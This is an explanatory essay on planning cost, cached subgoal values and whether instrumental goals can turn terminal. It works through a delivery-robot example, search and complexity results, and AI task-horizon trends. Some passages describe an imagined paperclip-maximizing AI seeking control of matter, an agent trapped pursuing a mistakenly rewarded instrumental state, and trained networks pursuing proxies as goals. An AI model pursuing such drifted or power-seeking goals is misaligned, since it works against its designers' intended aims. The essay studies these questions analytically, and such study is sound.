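# Planning cost, long horizons and the pressure to store the value of subgoals

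## Planning, stored value and the argument to be tested

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by using a model of the world to predict what different sequences of actions would lead to. A route finder plans when it compares ways across a city, and a chess program plans when it examines sequences of moves and replies before it plays. The alternative is to use something stored, either a rule that gives the move directly or a previously learned estimate of how good a position is. Many capable systems combine the two.

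The mixture of planning and stored value matters for more than speed in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The computation needed for planning grows very quickly as tasks become longer and more varied. According to one argument, a capable system will therefore have to break its tasks into intermediate goals and store the value of each, and it can then come to pursue those goals for their own sake. A system that first sought money because money helped with its task would then keep seeking money when it no longer helped.

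### The robot and the depot

A delivery robot in a yard is carrying a parcel that has to go inside a depot. The depot door is locked, and the key hangs in an office next to the yard. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: where the robot is, whether it has the key, whether the door is open, and whether the parcel is still on board. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as driving to the office or taking the key. The robot's *world model* is what it uses to predict the results of its actions. It includes facts such as that the office is next to the yard and that the lock turns only with the key.

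The shortest successful plan has seven actions: drive to the office, take the key, drive back to the yard, drive to the depot door, unlock it, go in, and set the parcel down. The *horizon*, the number of decisions between now and the outcome that matters, is therefore seven. The *branching factor*, written *b*, is the average number of options at each decision. If the robot has four, there are 16,384 sequences of seven actions, nearly all of them useless, and a planner without guidance may have to search a large share of them. *Task breadth* is how many different goals and situations one agent must handle. It is very small for this robot, but would be much larger if the robot served forty sites with different locks and also collected returns.

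There are two common ways to measure how good a state is. *Cost-to-go* is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from a state, and it is used when the aim is to keep that cost low. If each action takes a minute, the cost-to-go in the yard is seven minutes without the key and four with it. *Value* is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state, where reward is the score that defines the task. If the robot earns 10 points for the delivery and loses one for every minute, the yard is worth 3 points without the key and 6 with it.

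A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state without any planning. For example, a policy might have the robot drive to the office whenever it is in the yard without the key. A *subgoal* is an intermediate state that the agent pursues because it leads to the final goal. Holding the key is a subgoal, since it helps the robot reach the goal its designers set but is not that goal itself.

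### Two ways to know that the key matters

The robot can work backwards from the delivery. The parcel has to be inside, so the door has to be open, so the robot has to unlock it, and that takes the key. The robot must repeat this reasoning on every trip, but it also gets the right answer on unusual days. If a caretaker has left the door open, the robot doesn't need the key, and the plan shrinks to three actions with no visit to the office.

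The robot can instead store a number. After some weeks of deliveries, its memory holds the two values for the yard, 6 and 3, or just their difference, 3 points for having the key. This is a *stored value* (or cached value), which the agent worked out or learned earlier and now looks up. A stored number that gives the worth of reaching a subgoal, but not the reasons for it, is a *subgoal worth*. Looking it up takes almost no computation. On the day the door is open, though, the stored number is still 3, so the robot spends three minutes fetching a key it does not need.

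Psychologists have found the same contrast in animals and people. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews the experiments on goal-directed and habitual behaviour and matches each kind to a family of algorithms. Model-based control builds and searches a tree of possible futures, which requires unrealistic amounts of processing and working memory as the tree gets deeper. Model-free control instead uses stored values, which reflect what outcomes were worth in the past. When an outcome loses its worth, its stored value doesn't change until new experience corrects it. Dolan and Dayan treat the two as ends of a spectrum. The robot could combine them, for instance by planning three steps ahead and then looking up the stored value of the state it would reach.

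Storing a subgoal's value is sound only if reaching the subgoal tends to lead to the goal regardless of how one got there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out this condition in the 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He starts with a decision-maker that has only a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility for each outcome and the probability of each outcome given each action. This scheme has no means, because every action leads straight to an outcome. It is also extremely inefficient, because an "action" may have to stand for a whole sequence of acts, and the number of possible sequences is enormous. Means provide a shortcut. If some state B tends to lead to C however one got to B, a planner can first look for a B that leads to C and then for an A that leads to B. On this view, instrumental value is "purely an aid to the efficient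 computation of plans", and the planner should discard it wherever the regularity fails. In Yudkowsky's example, a driver who needs to get into a car to buy chocolate would not rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would achieve the subgoal.

### The argument in six premises

An agent pursues an *instrumental goal* for what it leads to and a *terminal goal* for its own sake. *Terminalization* is the change from pursuing a goal as a means to pursuing it for its own sake.

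1. Each further step of horizon multiplies the cost of search.
2. A broader set of tasks multiplies the planning that an agent has to do.
3. Computing power does not keep pace.
4. So capable agents must use subgoals.
5. They must also store what the subgoals are worth, since working it out afresh each time would bring the cost back.
6. A stored worth can become terminal.

Premises 1 to 3 concern costs. The remaining three are separate claims, though they are easy to read as a single claim, and support for one is not support for the next.

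Premise 4 requires that tasks split into pieces that an agent can plan more or less independently. Even if they do, premise 5 is still open, because a robot can use subgoals without storing any value for them. It can divide a delivery into getting the key, opening the door and setting the parcel down, plan each short stretch, and derive the division from the delivery every time. In *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, Yudkowsky describes a similar chain of subgoals for an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Its subgoal is always to get control of matter in a way that still allows it to make paperclips from that matter, and the smaller subgoals, down to laying rails for a cart of titanium, have similar conditions. He concedes that an efficient planner working on the rails will think little about what the cart is for. But he thinks checking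 against the final goal would still take little computation, and that a competent agent would do better to check even if this added 5%. The 5% is a figure for the sake of argument and the agent is an ideal one, so this is not evidence about real systems. It does show that premise 5 holds only if deriving a subgoal's value still takes too much computation after the agent has split the task into pieces.

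Storage does not presuppose subgoals either. A chess program can store an estimate for any position whatever, including positions it would never aim for.

Premise 6 needs another step, because a stored value is not the same kind of thing as a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) formalize the difference in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. A reward function measures what each state is worth in itself, while a value function also counts the reward that can follow from it. An agent that stores values correctly and uses them as forecasts of reward keeps its terminal goals.

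An agent can behave badly when its reward function counts value as reward, and in some environments a small error of this kind is enough. Marklund and colleagues construct an example with three states. A common state pays 0, an instrumental state pays −1, and a terminal state pays a large amount, *M*. At each step the agent can stay or move. A move from the common state reaches the instrumental state only with a small probability, ε. A move from the instrumental state always reaches the terminal state, which sends the agent back to the common one. If *M* = 20 and ε = 1/100, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. If the reward function mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of 1, a twentieth of *M*, instead of −1, staying there appears to earn 1 a step, while the circuit appears to earn about 0.21. An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward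 stays there and really earns −1 a step, the worst possible result. Similarly, the delivery robot would stay in the office with the key forever.

The confusion in that paper, however, arises when a system learns a reward function from people's choices, and people sometimes choose vegetables for their health rather than their taste. Whether an agent's own stored values tend to turn into goals is a separate, disputed question.

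### Where the argument comes from

Much of the reasoning goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They ask when training, which adjusts a neural network until it does well on some objective, will produce a network that itself searches through possible plans, and when it will produce a bundle of heuristics instead. In the theory of search, a *heuristic* is a quickly computed estimate of cost-to-go that guides the search. Hubinger and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any shortcut that training has tuned. Training can tune these shortcuts in advance, which is enough for tic-tac-toe, or the network can search for good actions when it runs. Because developers of many models use far more computation to train them than to run them, Hubinger and colleagues generally expect training to produce shortcuts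 in such models.

Go, chess and shogi were the cases where heuristics alone did not scale. The best programs for these games in 2019 ran a tree search that programmers had written in by hand, with learned heuristics to guide it. Hubinger and colleagues attribute the advantage of search to the diverse, branching nature of the games, and they sketch a toy model of why diversity should matter. An environment has *N* kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. Training can supply *P* bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a network that can do *x* bits of search for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of that budget, and the rest has to cover all *N* situations. Each situation therefore gets

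(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, and training settles on the *x* that makes this largest. One more bit of search takes *f*′(*x*)/*N* away from each situation and gives it 1, so building in more search pays as long as *f*′(*x*) is smaller than *N*. The more varied the environment, the more search.

This is in tension with premise 2. Breadth in the toy model favours planning over storage, because stored answers have to cover every situation in advance, while a planner deals only with the situation it faces. A broader set of tasks requires more plans, but not necessarily longer ones. The network's limited computing power at run time, which the paper mentions in a footnote, keeps *x* from growing without end. The pressure to store would then have to come mostly from long horizons and limited compute, which are premises 1 and 3. Hubinger and colleagues describe the model's simplifying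 assumptions as questionable, including the assumption that the difficulty of building a searcher hardly depends on the environment it will search in.

An early form of premises 5 and 6 appears in the same paper. If developers penalize a network for the time it takes to run, training will tend to move computation into the training process, which can include finding which proxies go along with the objective. The network can then pursue the proxies directly and skip the inference. The paper's example is evolution. Humans care about food, company and avoiding pain, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that more complex environments strengthen this pressure because pre-computation saves more work there, though it is worthwhile only if the link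 between proxy and objective is fairly stable.

In this account, training gives the agent the proxy as a goal from the beginning, so premises 5 and 6 are met in one step. No agent stores the value of a subgoal and later loses track of the reason. Even good evidence for this account would not show what happens to an agent that caches its own results while it runs. Hubinger and colleagues were also hypothesizing. They deliberately gave theoretical considerations instead of concrete examples because they expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

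The rival expectation also starts from the amount of computation that planning takes. An agent with more computing power can work out afresh on every trip whether it needs the key, so agents should store less as they become more capable.

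## How the cost of search grows with horizon and task breadth

An agent that plans from scratch has to search through its possible plans, and their number grows exponentially with the horizon. With *b* options at each decision, there are *b^d* possible sequences of *d* decisions. Search programs arrange these sequences as a tree, with the current state as the root, each action as a branch to a new state, and the states *d* actions away as the leaves. The delivery robot's tree has 4^7 = 16,384 leaves, one for each sequence of seven actions. Doubling the horizon squares the number of leaves, so if the key hung further away and the shortest plan took fourteen actions, the tree would have 268,435,456.

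Most of the computation happens at the last step. Three quarters of the states in the robot's tree are leaves, and in a chess tree, where there are more options, the share is about 97%. Searching one step further therefore always takes more computation than searching all the earlier steps combined.

### What pruning saves in chess

In a two-player game, a program can skip much of the tree and still find the best move. The standard method, alpha-beta search, rejects a move once it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. Suppose a chess program playing White has found that one move leads to an even game if Black replies as well as possible. It then examines another move and soon finds a reply that wins White's queen. It doesn't need to examine Black's other replies, since Black can always choose that one and White already has a better move.

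Alpha-beta pruning saves the most when the program examines the best move first in every position. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1975) that the number of leaves then falls from *b^d* to 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 when *d* is even. To establish a position's value, the program has to try every move for one side but only one good reply for the other, so in effect the tree branches only at every other level.

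Chess players have about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A *ply* is a move by one player. At a depth of ten plies, the full tree has about 2.8 × 10^15 leaves, and a perfectly ordered search examines about 105 million of them. Perfect ordering is an ideal, because a program that always knew the best move would not need to search. If the moves come in random order, the count is roughly *b*^(3*d*/4), where *b* is the number of moves per position and *d* is the depth, or about 4 × 10^11 at ten plies. Good programs get much closer to the ideal by using heuristics to guess the order, so even an exact search gets much of its speed from quick estimates.

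By the same formula, a machine that can examine *N* leaves can search exhaustively to a depth of log *N* / log *b*, so its depth grows only linearly when computing power grows exponentially. With *b* = 35, ten times as much computing power adds log 10 / log 35, or about 0.65 of a ply, and about 1.3 plies with perfect pruning. A machine a million times faster gains about four plies, or eight with perfect pruning.

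Claude Shannon estimated the number of possible chess games in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He assumed about 30 legal moves in each position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a typical game of 40 moves by each side gives 10^120. A machine that examined a trillion of these games every second would need about 3 × 10^100 years to choose its first move. Shannon also considered a dictionary that listed the right move for every position, but judged it equally impractical because it would need roughly 10^43 entries.

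### Counting states instead of sequences

There are far fewer positions than games because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. A tree search that doesn't recognise repeated positions will analyse them again every time they come up.

The robot can be in the yard, in the office, at the depot door or inside. It has the key or doesn't, the door is locked or open, and the parcel is on board or delivered. The problem therefore has at most 32 states, compared with 16,384 sequences of seven actions. *Dynamic programming* works out one value for each state. It first gives every state with a delivered parcel a cost-to-go of zero. It then sweeps repeatedly through the other states, setting each one's cost-to-go to one more than the lowest cost-to-go it can reach with a single action. After seven sweeps the yard has its correct figure of seven. Each sweep looks at 32 × 4 = 128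 pairs of a state and an action, so seven sweeps take 896 look-ups. A fourteen-action plan would take twice as many.

Dynamic programming therefore needs little extra compute for a longer horizon, but it needs a lot when there are many states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that it updates every state and action in each sweep, and that the "curse of dimensionality" restricts it to problems that are small or can be made small. Each new feature of the situation multiplies the number of states. If the robot carried 40 parcels, each delivered or still on board, the parcels alone would give 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. In Rawat's simulations, though, exact dynamic programming generally matches or beats methods that learn from samples where it is feasible.

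### When outcomes are uncertain

Chance adds branches to the search tree. If each of the robot's four actions can turn out in three ways, perhaps because the office is shut or the yard is blocked, a search has to follow 4 × 3 = 12 branches at every step. Seven steps then give about 36 million leaves. Some actions have unlimited possible outcomes, for example when a delay could last any length of time. A fixed sequence of actions is also no longer a good enough plan, because the best next action depends on what has happened so far.

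Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed how to plan in such conditions in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of repeated decisions under chance. Their planner needs only a simulator that returns a random next state and a reward for any state and action. It tries each action from the current state a fixed number of times, does the same from every state that results, and continues to a depth *H*. Then it works back up the tree, averaging the samples for each action and keeping the best average at each state, until it has an estimate for every action available in the current state. It takes the action with the highest estimate and repeats the process from the next state.

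With |*A*| actions and *C* samples of each, the tree has (|*A*|*C*)^*H* leaves. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states, because a sample average is about equally reliable whether there are a hundred possible outcomes or a billion. If ε is the loss of value the user will accept, the computation needed is roughly (|*A*|/ε)^*H*. Four actions and ten samples of each give 64,000 leaves at depth 3 and about 1.6 × 10^11 at depth 7, whether the world has 32 states or 10^43. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that any planner with access only to a simulator needs computation that grows exponentially with *H* in some cases.

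Sparse sampling is therefore practical in an enormous world if the horizon is short, and dynamic programming is practical over a long horizon if the world is small. The argument about capable agents concerns long tasks in an enormous world, where both methods need too much computation.

### Two measurements

Planners in practical use search selectively, but the amount of search can still grow quickly with the horizon. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) measured this growth in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulation, an agent has to pass through moving gaps in two thick rotating walls to reach a goal. A learned policy proposes each action. If the action would lead to a state from which the agent might not be able to stop safely, a planner takes over and looks for a better way to stay safe. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which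 spends most of its effort on promising branches and samples the rest less often. Expanding a state means adding its successors to the search tree. As the horizon increased from 2 to 9, the average number of expansions the planner needed to explore ten states at that depth rose roughly exponentially.

The result comes from a single environment and ten states, a very small sample of a tree that can have a billion leaves at depth 9. It fits the expectation that choosing branches well slows the growth but leaves it exponential.

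For their main experiments, Banerjee and colleagues used 100 expansions and a horizon of 5, which took 0.4 seconds per decision in unoptimized code. Agents with horizons of 5 and 9 reached the same final performance, although the agent with a horizon of 9 got there sooner. An agent with a horizon of 1 did substantially worse. A short horizon could work because the planner added a learned estimate of all later reward to the end of each plan.

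People also seem to take longer over plans that need more search. For *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025) recruited 86 people to build virtual block towers section by section. Participants could think for as long as they liked before each section but had four seconds to place each block, so they had to plan in advance. The researchers ran a search program on the same sections, and the number of states it examined predicted planning time fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. In 66% of comparisons between sections of equal size, people took longer over the one for which the program examined more states. The experiment shows a link between search and human effort, but the plans were short, about nine seconds of thought on average, so it is weak evidence about how effort grows over long horizons.

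### Breadth and replanning

Adding tasks increases computation much less than lengthening the plan. If the robot serves forty sites and plans each delivery separately, the computation is 40 × *b^d*, which with four options per decision is the same as lengthening a single plan by about 2.7 actions. Breadth affects the exponential part only when it adds options at each decision. A robot with eight options instead of four has 128 times as many sequences of seven actions.

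Replanning also multiplies the amount of search, by a factor that depends on what goes wrong. If the robot searches again after every action and nothing sets it back, each search is shorter than the one before, and all seven together cover 21,844 sequences, only a third more than the first alone. A surprise that sends the robot back to the start, such as a lost key, requires another full-size search. An agent whose work never ends, and which always looks seven actions ahead, needs a full-size search for every action. At 1,000 actions a day, it covers about 16 million sequences daily.

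A complete table of stored answers would avoid both multipliers when the agent acts, but it needs an entry for every combination of state and goal. A million states and 10,000 goals make 10^10 entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. A modern computer can hold that, but only twenty yes-or-no features are enough to produce a million states, and ten more would raise the table to about 10^13 entries.

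Breadth is therefore at least as much of a problem for exact storage as for planning. The same is true in the toy model in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. How useful storage is depends partly on how often the same questions recur. A neural network can also avoid storing most of the table by giving similar answers for similar states, though this causes some errors.

### Computing power and the length of tasks

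According to premise 3, computing power does not keep pace with these costs, but it has grown fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train a leading language model has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Its researchers have also measured the supply of chips. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) tracks the total capacity of AI chips since 2022, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) tracks the capacity sold each quarter since 2024. Planning happens when a model runs, so the most relevant series may be in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), which estimates the capacity for running models as agents.

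The table converts each growth rate into extra depth of exhaustive search in chess, with 35 options per ply.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Extra plies per year, full tree | Extra plies per year, perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip capacity sold per quarter | 2.5× | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Total AI chip capacity | 3.3× | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6× | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Training compute of leading models | 5× | 0.45 | 0.91 |

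Ten years of growth at the fastest of these rates would multiply computing power almost ten million times and add between four and nine plies. The rates are for total computing power across the industry or in a training run, and each agent's share may grow more slowly if many more agents are running. Growth rates also vary over time. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that growth in quarterly chip capacity was roughly sixfold in 2023 before it fell to 2.5×.

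The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has grown faster still. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it with the *50% time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. This is the time human experts typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's original tasks, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take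 a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. For Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set it introduced in January 2026, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

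Agents went from five-hour tasks to forty-hour ones while computing power grew perhaps fivefold. If an hour of work were one decision with four options, exhaustive search would need 4^35, or about 10^21, times as much computation for the longer task. So the agents cannot be searching exhaustively over anything like hours, and the exponential growth of search did not stop them from handling longer tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether they manage this through learned policies, subgoals, stored values or something else.

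Hours of human work are a poor measure of search depth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty and notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people. This is largely because agents take fewer actions, for example by writing a program in one go where a person would write and revise. The human hours also include the time a newcomer needs to understand an unfamiliar project.

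Difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Length also leaves much of the variation in difficulty unexplained. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

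A long task doesn't necessarily require a long plan. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, since many agents could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem nobody could have foreseen. An agent can handle much of that by planning a few steps, acting, and planning again with what it has learned, so the amount of planning grows much more with the number of surprises than with the length of the task.

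Search also needs a way to tell good leaves from bad ones, and a task's length in hours doesn't measure how hard that is. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in the November update were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, where a program can often check the result. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Looking further ahead would not help much with such a task if the agent cannot recognize a good design.

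## What complexity theory proves about planning

Exhaustive search is slow, but that does not rule out a faster way to plan. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory any algorithm needs for a problem in the worst case. For planning, this depends mainly on how the problem is represented and how much of the situation the agent can observe.

### Four classes of problem

Theorists sort problems into classes by the resources they need. Each class below contains the ones before it.

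- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square.
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, such as 2^*n* for an input of size *n*.

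Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every possible group. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, and it was still open in early December 2026.

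A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm can translate every problem in the class into it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the class. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. P and EXPTIME therefore differ, so an EXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whatever the answer to P versus NP.

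Deciding whether the delivery robot can finish within seven actions is in NP, because we can check a proposed plan by simulating it. Planning problems may not be in NP when the shortest plan is too long to write down.

### Lists of states and compact descriptions

Planning is in P if the planner receives a complete list of the states, with the possible results of every action in each. Dynamic programming solves it, even when the results are uncertain.

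Each new feature multiplies the number of states but adds only a line to the description of the problem. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot whose world has six features and 400 states. Ten more yes-or-no features would make 409,600 states. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the length of the description.

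Planning programs usually work from such descriptions. The classic language for them is STRIPS, which lists for each action the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. For example, the robot can unlock the depot door only if it is at the door with the key, and unlocking makes the door open. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* (Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues, 2013) likewise describes planning of this kind as hard even under strong restrictions on the form of the problem. *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* puts two variants in the same class: finding the lowest-cost plan, and choosing which goals are worth their cost.

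A planning problem with a short description can have a very long solution. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, takes 2^64 − 1 moves with 64 discs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A simple rule gives every move in this puzzle, but in general there may be no such rule.

A planner can still decide whether a plan exists without much memory, using a method Walter Savitch published in 1970. To check whether a plan of up to eight actions leads from one state to another, it tries every state as a halfway point and tests whether each half can be done in at most four actions. It splits those halves in the same way until it reaches single actions. It only has to store one chain of halfway points at a time.

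The halfway points are subgoals, and the method stores no value for any of them, but it repeats a lot of work. For the delivery robot's 32 states and plans of up to eight actions, it may check 64^3 = 262,144 single steps, while dynamic programming needs 1,024 look-ups and a table of 32 numbers. This is a reason to store intermediate results. However, the table holds a cost-to-go for every state rather than values for selected subgoals, and it becomes exponentially large when the problem has a compact description.

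Compactly described planning problems are even harder when actions have random outcomes. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a policy can reach the goal with a given probability. The planner needs a response to every possible outcome, much as a chess player needs a response to every move the opponent might make. Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 1998 that the difficulty drops to a level between NP and PSPACE if the planner considers only plans of limited size.

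Chess is EXPTIME-complete when the board can be any size, as Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981. John Michael Robson proved the same for Go under the basic ko rule in 1983. These theorems do not apply to the standard boards, which have a finite number of positions, so in principle a dictionary like Shannon's would be enough.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The results so far assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Suppose instead that the caretaker sometimes leaves the depot door open, and the robot can see the door only when next to it. In the yard, the robot could then be in either of two states, so it has to plan with a *belief*, which is a probability for each state it might be in.

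Let *p* be the probability that the door is open. If the robot fetches the key first, the delivery takes seven actions when the door is locked and six when it is open, or 7 − *p* on average. If the robot goes to the door first, the delivery takes three actions when the door is open and nine when it is locked, because the robot has to go back for the key. That averages 9 − 6*p*, so going to the door first is better when *p* is above 0.4.

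The right action in the yard now depends on *p*, and each new observation changes *p*. The robot has to plan over beliefs instead of states, and there are many more beliefs. If it could be unsure about everything, a belief would be a list of 32 probabilities. Even with each probability rounded to a tenth, there are about 1.1 billion lists, and rounding to a hundredth gives about 10^30. Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) are the standard model of planning with hidden states. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) notes that a sufficiently fine grid of beliefs grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so dynamic programming over the grid takes exponential time.

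Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete even when the planner receives the full list of states and the horizon is no longer than that list. With the same list, the problem is in P if the agent can see everything.

Without a limit on the horizon, the problem is *undecidable*. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. The robot's belief may take a new value after every observation, so there may be no finite table to complete. An agent can avoid this result by giving less weight to later rewards and accepting a plan slightly worse than the best, because it can then ignore everything beyond some point in the future.

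Better observations also make planning easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gives an algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time when observations are informative enough to tell different beliefs apart. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm works because the effect of an early mistake in the belief fades as observations accumulate.

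### A compact value function that is expensive to find

An agent that stored the right values would not need to search. In many problems a few numbers could represent those values, so the remaining question is how much work it takes to find them.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, studied a planner that has a simulator and a list of *d* features for every state and action. The planner knows that some set of *d* weights exists for which the weighted sum of an action's features exactly equals the total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, but it isn't given the weights. If it had them, it could choose the best action in any state without calling the simulator again, so a thousand weights could replace a table of action values of any length.

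Weisz and his co-authors proved that finding a good action can still take a number of simulator calls that is exponential in *d* or in the horizon *H*, whichever is smaller. In their notation, the worst case needs at least

min(*e*^Ω(*d*), Ω(2^*H*))

calls, where Ω(*x*) means at least some constant times *x*. The bound applies to any planner that must come close to the best total reward, so the planner does not escape it by accepting a slightly worse plan.

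The proof constructs a problem in which the planner must find one good action among a number of actions that is exponential in *d*. The good action is the same in every state, and taking it earns a reward and ends the useful part of the episode. Any other action leads further down a tree and gives no reward until the last step, where the reward is random and its average depends very slightly on which action is the good one. The features of different actions are nearly orthogonal, so trying one action reveals almost nothing about the others. The planner can either try the actions one at a time, which takes exponentially many calls in *d*, or sample the last step often enough to detect the slight difference in average reward, which takes exponentially many in *H*.

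The result depends on this huge set of actions. In *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021) gave an algorithm, TensorPlan, that needs only polynomially many simulator calls, given a similar promise about the values of states and a small, fixed number of actions. They left open how long the computation takes once the planner has the simulator's answers.

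*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for a closely related problem with only two actions, unless NP = RP. RP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with a limited chance of error. The two-action problem has deterministic transitions but random rewards. If the rewards are deterministic too, the time needed is only proportional to *d* times *H*. The proof is evidence that a planner can have enough data to determine a good policy and still be unable to compute it in a reasonable time.

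### What each result rests on

Some of these results hold without any unproved assumption, while others are only as good as the conjecture behind them.

| Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| No algorithm handles hidden states with an unlimited horizon | No assumption |
| Linear values can take exponentially many simulator calls to find (Weisz and colleagues) | No assumption |
| Compact planning with chance needs exponential time, as do chess and Go on boards of any size | No assumption |
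| STRIPS planning has no polynomial-time algorithm, and nor does finite-horizon planning with hidden states | P ≠ PSPACE, which would follow from P ≠ NP |
| Two-action planning with linear values has no polynomial-time algorithm | NP ≠ RP, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP |
| Planning with linear values takes time exponential in a power of *d* or *H* (Kane and colleagues) | A form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted |

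The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is about 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms.

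In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where O hides a constant. An internal Claude model found a similar algorithm independently, as Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The algorithms are deterministic, so they also refute the randomized version of the hypothesis that Kane and colleagues used.

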